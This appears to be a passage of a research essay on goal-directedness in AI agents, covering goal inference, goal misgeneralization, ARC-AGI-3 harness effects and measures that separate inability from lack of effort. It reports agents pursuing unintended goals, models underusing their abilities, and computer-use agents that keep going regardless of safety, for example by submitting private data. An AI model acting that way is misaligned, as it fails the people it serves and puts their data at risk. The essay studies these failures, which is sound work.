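Suppose an agent stands three steps to the right of a ball and three steps to the left of a block, and an observer thinks it equally likely to want either. The agent steps left. If it wants the ball, the shortest route that starts left takes three steps, and the shortest that starts right takes five. If it wants the block, these numbers are reversed. With $\beta=1$, the probability that it wants the ball rises to 88% after this step and 98% after a second step left. With $\beta=0.1$, the same two steps raise the probability to only 55% and then 60%.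 If the agent moves at random, the observer learns nothing from its steps about what it wants.

An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ has to estimate the agent's efficiency and its goal together. An inefficient agent whose goal is the ball may take the same path as an efficient agent with a different goal. Watching several trials helps, because an efficient agent keeps ending up in the same place.

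### Infants against neural networks

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave infants and neural networks the same test, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which uses short silent animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. Each task shows eight examples of an agent's behaviour, followed by an ending that fits the agent's apparent goal and one that doesn't. The researchers measured how long 11-month-olds looked at each ending and how far each ending departed from the networks' predictions. The three networks had trained on thousands of similar animations.

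The infants gave a clear result on two of the six tasks. They were surprised when an agent went to a new object after the objects had swapped places, and when an agent that had always moved efficiently took a needless detour. The networks also predicted that efficient agents would stay efficient, more strongly than the infants did, but none treated a particular object as the agent's goal. One network predicted that the agent would return to the same place, and the other two made no clear prediction.

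Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their model on the full benchmark, where random guessing is right half the time. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same three kinds of network.

| What the observer should expect | Infants' result | Bayesian model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps to its preferred object | Clear | 99.7% | 26–48% |
| An efficient agent avoids detours | Clear | 95–97% | 93–100% |
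| A different agent may prefer a different object | Not clear | 99.2% | 48–50% |
| An agent settles for another object if it can't reach the preferred one | Not clear | 99.7% | 74–82% |
| An agent uses a tool only when it needs one | Not clear | 98.5% | 67–80% |

The Bayesian model did so well largely because its designers built in the assumptions that agents have preferences and pursue them with some efficiency. They also gave it the position of every object, so it didn't have to interpret video. Since it succeeded on tasks where the infants showed no clear expectation, it is better seen as a solution to the benchmark than as a description of an infant's mind.

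Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks lack principles that infants possess. The evidence is good on one point, that infants link goals to objects, although the result in the larger of their two experiments was only just statistically significant ($p=0.049$). They also write that infants expect a previously *inefficient* agent to become efficient in new surroundings. The support for this claim is weak, because the infants' looking times in that task did not differ significantly, and the researchers rely instead on the result not being reliably different from the one for efficient agents.

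Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video transformer, a newer type of network, matched infants more closely than the three small networks did, though its errors led them to qualify this result. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) reports that models trained on both images and text are good at recognising what people intend but poor at working out what others can see. So the failure of the three small networks doesn't show that neural networks in general can't infer goals.

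### Goals that people invent

Play makes goals harder to infer, because people at play often avoid the efficient path. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz found that four- and five-year-olds go to unnecessary trouble when they play, although they act efficiently when they need to get something done. If a child hops across a room, it makes more sense to suppose that the child has chosen the goal of getting there by hopping than that the child only wants to get there and is very inefficient.

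Adults do this as well. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in one grocery shop's car park. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention this case in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* and present a way to study such goals systematically. They let participants explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, then asked each to invent a scored single-player game. This produced 98 usable games.

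The researchers translated each game by hand into a program that scores a record of what a player did. A program for a throwing game might check that the player held a ball, that the ball then flew through the air, and that it came to rest in the bin. This format let the researchers count the structures that make up each goal. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People evidently build most of a new goal from familiar parts and then add something unusual. They also kept to physically sensible goals, such as throwing balls and stacking blocks. A few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

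Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It scores each game on 89 features, using weights learned by comparing the human games with scrambled versions of them. It repeatedly alters or recombines games and keeps the highest-scoring game of each type. A hundred people rated a mixture of human and generated games without knowing which was which. When a generated game was of the same type as a human one, the ratings did not differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Raters found games of types that no participant had invented less human-like, by 1.4 points on a five-point scale. The parts of these games often made sense individually but didn't fit together.

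This tests whether an AI system can invent and describe goals, but the system never tries to achieve them. Describing a goal, even in detail, doesn't require wanting to achieve it. The researchers had also asked and paid the human participants to invent games. The study therefore shows what kinds of goals people can come up with, but not when they would commit to one on their own.

ARC-AGI-3 has no comparable measure, since it scores only success as its designers defined it. Lidayan and colleagues came somewhat closer when they let people play Crafter without an objective, but the learning programs they compared with those players all pursued rewards that the researchers had chosen. Davidson and colleagues discuss agents that set their own goals during training. They call these goals "impoverished" compared with people's, because they are often just a position for the agent or an object,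 or a short phrase.

A more direct test would be to put an agent in a rich environment with no instructions and see whether it settles on an objective and keeps to it when obstacles arise. Persistence matters because a system that keeps producing new ideas and dropping them isn't very goal-directed.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it and that it didn't choose the way Gareth Wild chose his. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced several such agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent remains capable in a changed environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

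Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going for the coin throughout training.

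Its designers could have prevented much of this by varying the coin's position in training. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which an agent kept learning in the changed levels and pursued the coin there without any further reward information.

In a second game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The researchers then reversed the proportions, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to gather them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

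The agent seems to have learned to value keys in themselves. It gathered more keys than it needed, which resembles power-seeking but doesn't meet the definition, because the extra keys no longer helped with any further goal. During training, nobody could have told this preference apart from sensible preparation.

A low score can't distinguish such an agent from an aimless one, but its path sometimes can. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$:

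$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing a goal $R$, averaged over many possible goals. The second is its probability if a "device" is following a fixed rule $d$ that need not serve any goal. The weights $\eta$ give the prior probability of each goal or rule. They tried this on a small grid where the agent had to reach a particular square.

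| Behaviour after a change | Reaches the square? | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the square used to be | No | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck after an unfamiliar start | No | 7% |
| Finds the square wherever it is | Yes | 99.99% |

The first two policies both fail, but the method classifies only the first as goal-directed. The method works here because the only possible goals are the squares of a small grid. In larger environments, the possible goals are hard to list, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

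Even when an agent is clearly pursuing a goal, observers may struggle to identify it. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To check, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates how well the agent is doing gave its highest value just before the wall, so the network's actions and evaluations suggested different goals.

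Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that a system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. If it can't, the failure is one of capability. They require only that the behaviour fits some goal, not that the system represents or desires one.

One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside a bot that always followed that order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one spot, an ordinary loss of capability. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It would have scored better by doing nothing or moving at random.

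ARC-AGI-3 scores can't fall below zero, so an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can earn the same zero as one that plays randomly. Some of the failures in spring 2026 resemble goal misgeneralization. In ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a mistaken theory about clicking, then kept trying to fill each target on the second level, which required something else. The CoinRun agent had likewise learned a rule that worked until the levels changed.

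But Opus was told to win and apparently thought that filling the targets would do it, so a false belief about the game is the more natural explanation. Researchers could test this by telling the model how the game is actually won. If it had only misunderstood the game, it should at least try something else. The CoinRun agent could not take instructions and would have kept running to the right.

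## Memory over a long game and the rise in scores during 2026

A player who has worked out how to win ls20 still has to remember it on the next level. The figure in the corner of the screen shows the key's current form, so a player who loses count of the turns can compare it with the goal again. But the player has to remember which tile turns the key, that walking to the goal with the wrong colour cost a life, and which plan they are halfway through, because the screen shows none of these. The last level of the preview version shows only part of the map, so the player also has to remember the layout.

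People remember such things without trying, but a language model doesn't automatically carry them from one turn to the next. Playing a game doesn't change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and it handles each request separately, so its only information about the current game is the latest frame and whatever else the harness sends. On each turn, the model usually reasons in private and then writes a visible reply containing its action. Whoever builds the harness decides how much of the reasoning, the replies and the earlier frames to include in the next request.

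### OpenAI's July experiment

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize tested it in July 2026. The model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so OpenAI's staff examined how the test worked. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official setup.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them. Second, once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if every action produces one frame, the history holds about 42 turns. The result of a test on turn 10 would disappear by about turn 53. The human baseline for one public game is 1,843 actions, far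 more than the history could hold.

OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, *compaction*, summarises a conversation when it grows too long, so the model keeps the gist of the early turns. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. With its earlier reasoning available, it reasoned more briefly per move and followed more coherent strategies. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

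OpenAI stood to benefit from this result and reported only the combined effect of the two settings. But the drop in tokens supports its explanation. If the new setup had helped only by letting the model think more, the model should have produced more tokens.

ARC Prize found a similar effect in September on its own semi-private games. It ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two setups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and compresses long histories.

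| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled Astra's score in the standard harness but hardly changed it with the adapter. This suggests that in the standard harness, Astra was using the extra reasoning to work out again what it had already worked out. Runs with the adapter cost less at every level of effort. On the games that Astra solved with both setups at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

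In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. The harness preserves the model's visible replies, but the model loses its private reasoning on the next turn. Astra may have done better without private reasoning because it did its thinking in the visible replies.

Models could have avoided some of this loss by taking better notes. The original prompt included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model that copied its discoveries into every reply would have kept them after the oldest messages disappeared. But a model could easily have taken the prompt's request for "the exact action you want to take" to mean the action alone. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation later reworded the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%.

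### Harnesses with more than memory

Other teams gave models much more elaborate support. ARC Prize had researchers develop harnesses using only ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested them on public games the researchers hadn't seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Duke University harness solved the three familiar games in about as many actions as people take. On the unseen games, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87. The score on bp35 stayed at 0% even though the model could search all its past frames with code, so a complete record evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't know what to look for.

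By the summer, harnesses were close to solving the whole public set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a harness called Schema. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema scored 99% with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result.

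In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100% for Claude Opus 5 in its AVO system, which completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up code for graphics chips, and changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation for the games. AVO combines lasting memory and coding tools with a supervisor, a component that monitors the work as a whole and can step in when progress stalls. AVO needed 12% fewer actions than VISTA, the image-based harness from MIT.

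NVIDIA compares this 100% with a baseline of 30% for the model alone. That baseline matches Opus 5's official score, which comes from the harder semi-private games, so the harness probably contributed less than the comparison suggests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also warns that teams report their own public-set scores, which the foundation can't verify.

These systems show that models from mid-2026 could win the public games with the right support. They are weaker evidence about the effect of memory, because they also added code, supervision or second attempts. OpenAI's experiment isolates memory better because it changed little else.

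### From under 1% to 100%

The table lists the main results in order. "Official" refers to ARC Prize's minimal setup before September, when ARC Prize began reporting the standard harness and the provider adapter separately.

| Date in 2026 | System | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Four launch models | Official | Semi-private | 0.00–0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
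| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, run by OpenAI | Public | 13.3% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, history compressed | Public | 38.3% |
| 21 August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
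| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | Semi-private | 81.2% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |
| 4 December | Tufa Labs' winning entry | Offline, limited hardware | Competition | 72.56% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The technology site Paktechstan reported the competition score and the November scores in the standard harness from ARC Prize's announcement of 4 December. For the launch models, the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* gives slightly different scores, from 0.10% to 0.50%. The human baseline changed that month, which could only have raised the score of a given run. Some scores did rise, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which the new baseline can't explain.

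Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the minimal setup. The article's headline, however, understates the model's role, since both the model and the setup made a large difference. With minimal support on the semi-private games, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, an eightfold increase without the adapter. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones.

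The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar mistake by comparing Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had also roughly tripled Sol's semi-private score, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's score.

High scores were also less common than they appear from the table. On ARC Prize's list, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. Most of the scores above 90% belong to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

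Newer models may have improved partly by training on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that on the older ARC benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. The foundation took this as a sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. Its private ARC-AGI-3 games have little in common with the public ones, so memorised solutions can't account for the September scores. But a company could still have trained a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

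The competition also limits outside help by running entries on fixed hardware without internet access, so they can't call a frontier model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which ran a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics card for nine hours. The entry tested ideas in short batches of actions, then saved confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable programs to files. The files remained when the conversation grew too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, but a separate ranking decided the winner. No entry reached the 100% that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires for its $700,000 grand prize.

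### Which setup measures the model?

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure a model's general intelligence, but scores can also depend heavily on the intelligence of the people who design the harness. They can raise a score by writing strategies for the games into the software or choosing just the right tools, without making the model better at anything else. The foundation cites the Duke results as evidence, since the same harness nearly solved one game and did not help with another. It compares a model to a person who enters the testing centre with no briefing and no external tools. A shared minimal interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

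OpenAI replies that every benchmark, even a supposedly neutral one, measures a model together with its settings, prompt and harness. It trains and deploys its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so the official setup tested Sol under conditions that users of its main products never encounter. It recommends comparing models using the settings of those products. In effect, OpenAI is also recommending its own newer programming interface, but the argument doesn't depend on whose interface it is.

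ARC Prize's comparison with a person in the testing centre supports OpenAI on this point. The participants had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it an ability that every human player had, unlike the tools that AVO and Schema provided.

The objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction either, because they contain no strategies for these games and, with Astra, they worked on private games. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will be built into companies' products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The same seems to be happening with compaction.

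François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted this after OpenAI published its results. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear. In September ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines the two setups.

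The concern about parity is justified, because the choice of setup can change which model comes first. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, while ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter. Even a common interface may not have been neutral in July. According to The Decoder, the two sides disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

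The standard harness usefully measures whether a model can decide what is worth writing down and organise its own notes. But a model that has lost its earlier reasoning can't make full use of its abilities, so the adapter score is the better guide to capability. The standard score is closer to a lower bound.

### When forgetting looks like aimlessness

Sol followed coherent plans when it could see its earlier reasoning. In the official setup, with the same weights but without that reasoning, it pondered each move at length and got almost nowhere. At least part of what would have looked like the lack of a goal was therefore forgetting.

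Forgetting may also explain some of the failures from the spring, such as GPT-5.5 abandoning its correct theory of ar25 for one based on Tetris. A player that can't see why it preferred a theory has little reason to keep it, though ARC Prize treated the switch as a characteristic of the model. A list of ruled-out hypotheses, like the one Frieder's agent keeps, would at least stop a player from returning to the Tetris theory. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the failures of Opus 4.7, which usually kept its first theory even when it was wrong.

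Memory problems don't explain all of Sol's failures either. With both settings on, Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, even though these were the easier games. The gains from better memory don't show whether the remaining gap came from weaker abilities or from a failure to use them.

Pursuing a goal over hundreds of moves takes memory, so the same model can be more goal-directed in one harness than in another. In AVO, a supervisor can also intervene when the main agent gets stuck, so some of the persistence an observer sees may come from the supervisor rather than from Opus 5. Still, Opus 5's official score does not rule out building a persistent agent with it.

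Anyone assessing how persistently an AI agent pursues its goals should therefore test the whole system, including the model, its memory, its tools and any supervising component, and test it again when any of these changes, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI changed only two settings to turn a player that kept losing track of what it was doing into one that could finish a six-level game. Developers can also restrain an agent by limiting what it carries from one task to the next. The notes in ARC Prize's standard harness last for only one game, so a model that plays to win for a thousand moves there has not shown that it would pursue a goal for longer than one game.

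## Telling inability apart from a lack of goal-directedness

OpenAI's July experiment showed that forgetting had held GPT-5.6 Sol back, but not whether the model was fully using its remaining abilities. Similarly, a pupil who does poorly on an exam may not know the material, or may know it but have stopped after twenty minutes. The teacher can find out which by asking about each topic separately and seeing whether the answers improve.

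Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) do something similar with language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They separately test each ability a task requires, estimate how well the model could do the whole task if it used all of them, and compare this estimate with its actual performance.

### A measure that allows for ability

Their measure of goal-directedness is

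$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result on the task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the expected result if the model made full use of its abilities. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it only matches chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

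Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, whose heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.0 cm. A model that can measure well enough to find the two tallest every time, but whose towers average 16.4 cm, scores

$$\frac{16.4-15.0}{17.0-15.0}=0.7.$$

Suppose a second model measures so badly that 16.4 cm is the best average it could achieve. If it builds equally tall towers, it scores 1.

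To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$ for this task, the researchers ask the model only to measure a block and state its height, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors but otherwise chooses perfectly. In each of 10,000 runs, the simulation adds recorded errors to the true heights of some blocks, picks the two that now seem tallest, and records their true heights.

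### Too few measurements

The experiments use Blocksworld, a simple text environment in which the model types commands to measure and stack three to five blocks. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm for a single measurement to 0.2 cm. The instructions tell the model that repeated measurements improve its estimate.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
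|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Read the heights and name the best way to make two nearly equal towers | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
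| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build two nearly equal towers | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, the environment replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

The team tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor tower without taking any more.

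The results also show that goal-directedness differs from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to full goal-directedness on it because they built about as well as they did when building was their only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

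In the logs, the models nearly always recognized that they had to measure first, so a failure to understand what the larger task required is probably not why they neglected measuring. Longer conversations can also make models less accurate, but the team found that this did not explain the drop.

Encouragement is another way to check, because it can make a model try harder but can't teach it how to measure. In the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. At least some of its shortfall therefore came from not fully using the abilities it had. Everitt and colleagues write that even with encouragement, the model did far worse than it would have if it had fully used its abilities. But they also say its shortfall on this task was too small to be sure of, so the size of the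 remaining gap is unclear.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about a model. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a preset height, and the model could then start again or give up.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it slacks on both, the researchers underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained their models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that takes only one measurement could be pursuing brevity, even though it isn't putting full effort into the task.

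### Evidence from newer studies

All eight models are now obsolete. The closest newer studies examine related behaviour but don't repeat this study's calculation on current frontier models. According to *Instrumental Choices* (2026), most realistic tests of AI agents still measure what models can do, not what they tend to choose.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of encouragement and discouragement on five models, most of them from 2024. Telling a model that there was "no point in trying hard" reliably made its answers shorter and worse. Offering it $1,000, appealing to its sense of purpose or threatening punishment had mixed effects. The finding about discouragement therefore seems solid, but encouragement may do little for many models.

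In the same study, models rated their own motivation for each task from 0 to 100. Higher ratings were correlated with better work, and models usually chose the task they had rated higher. But the ratings also rose with the model's stated mastery of the task. A low rating may therefore mean that a model expects to fail, so these ratings don't separate motivation from ability either.

Persistence is also a poor measure of goal-directedness. In one experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models filled fishing nets with animals and could switch between goals. GPT-5 chose as well as people did after a switch, but it stuck with its current goal for too long, more so than people, and filled fewer nets on average. If the overall goal is to fill nets, this persistence is a failure to pursue it well.

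Some agents keep pursuing an instruction when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks designed to expose this fault. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of cases. An agent that does too little on one task may therefore still go too far on another. For example, an agent that takes too few measurements in Blocksworld could still submit someone's private data to complete a form.

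### Why Astra's two scores don't give the answer

The September results for GPT-6 Astra seem to offer a shortcut. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 98.6% with the provider adapter. Random play scores close to zero. Someone who took the lower score as Astra's actual result and the higher one as its full capability would calculate

$$\frac{62.7-0}{98.6-0}\approx 0.64$$

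and might conclude that Astra used about two-thirds of its abilities.

This conclusion would be wrong, because the formula compares what an agent does with what the same agent could do under the same conditions. Astra has less memory in the standard harness, so it is less capable there. A person who scores 63 on a memory test after a sleepless night and 99 after a good night's sleep may have tried equally hard both times. The 0.64 mostly reflects how much Astra depends on its earlier reasoning.

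The ratio also doubles, from 0.18 at low reasoning effort to 0.36 with private reasoning switched off. A measure of how fully Astra used its abilities should not rise that much when Astra stops reasoning in private.

Some of the gap could still be unused ability. Astra chose what to write in its notes, and fuller notes would have preserved more of its reasoning. To find out how much of the gap this explains, researchers would have to test the separate abilities inside the standard harness:

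- To test modelling, they could show Astra a recorded series of moves and ask it to predict the next frame.
- To test exploration, they could offer it two possible rules and ask which action would tell them apart.
- To test goal inference, they could show it several finished levels and ask what had ended them.
- To test planning, they could explain a game completely and have Astra finish a level.
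- To test memory, they could hand it a half-played game with its own notes and ask what it had established fifty moves earlier.

They would then have to simulate how many levels an agent with these abilities should finish, and in how many moves, since the score depends on both. This is harder than adding measurement errors to the heights of blocks, because what a player learns from an experiment in ls20 depends on the theory it already has, so a small early error can spoil everything after it. It would be simpler to look for the pattern from Blocksworld. If Astra tests a rule three times when that is its only task but only once during a game, it probably isn't using all of its ability in the game.

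The method would be least useful for the models that failed in March. If a model's abilities are so weak that even full use of them would win almost nothing, $R_{\text{full}}$ is close to $R_{\text{random}}$, and the formula divides one tiny number by another. The result could be almost anything. A score of 0.26% would have been evidence that a model wasn't fully using its abilities only if subtask tests had found those abilities to be substantial.

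The collapsing tower in Blocksworld is informative because the model can choose whether to start again. ARC Prize's limit on actions removes that choice, but ARC Prize could get similar evidence by lifting the limit on a sample of games and letting the agent quit.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that needs no separate estimate of ability. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its actions. On this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that a *utility function*, a score for how good each outcome is, predicts its actions better than chance.

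Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese at one end. An observer predicts the mouse's choices with a rule $\pi_\beta$ like the one in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of goal inference, in which a larger $\beta$ makes the mouse more likely to choose the better action. In simplified notation, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right)\right],$$

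where $n$ is the number of possible actions and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The first term shows how well the goal predicts each action, and the second how well pure guessing does.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction an 80% chance. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$. Giving each direction a 50% chance yields $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

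The table applies both measures to four mice, assuming that the observer can see where the cheese is but doesn't know what the mouse smells. For the measure from Everitt and colleagues, the result is how often the mouse gets the cheese, and random choice succeeds half the time.

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smells perfectly and follows its nose | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
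| Smells the right direction 80% of the time and follows its nose | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Smells perfectly but picks a side at random on 40% of tries | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Smells perfectly and always goes the other way | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

Both measures give the first mouse, a competent player that tries, their highest possible score. The two measures differ on the second mouse, which does its best with a poor nose. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't distinguish the second mouse from the third, which has a good nose and often ignores it. The fourth mouse consistently avoids cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure treats this as strongly goal-directed, since the behaviour isn't accidental, and add that anyone who prefers a negative score can reverse the sign.

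If the observer found out what the second mouse smelled, the hypothesis that it wants cheese would predict every move, and the mouse's score would rise to 0.69. Much of what looks like weak goal-directedness can come from judging an agent by the world as it is rather than as the agent perceives it.

The measure also depends on how hard the goal is to reach by accident. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The score for pursuing that goal fell even though the agent still played optimally, because more ways of moving would also have done well. In contrast, random play almost never wins the private games in ARC-AGI-3. By this reasoning, Astra's wins are strong evidence that it was directed towards winning, whatever its abilities, while the launch models' losses are much weaker evidence that those models were not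 directed towards winning.

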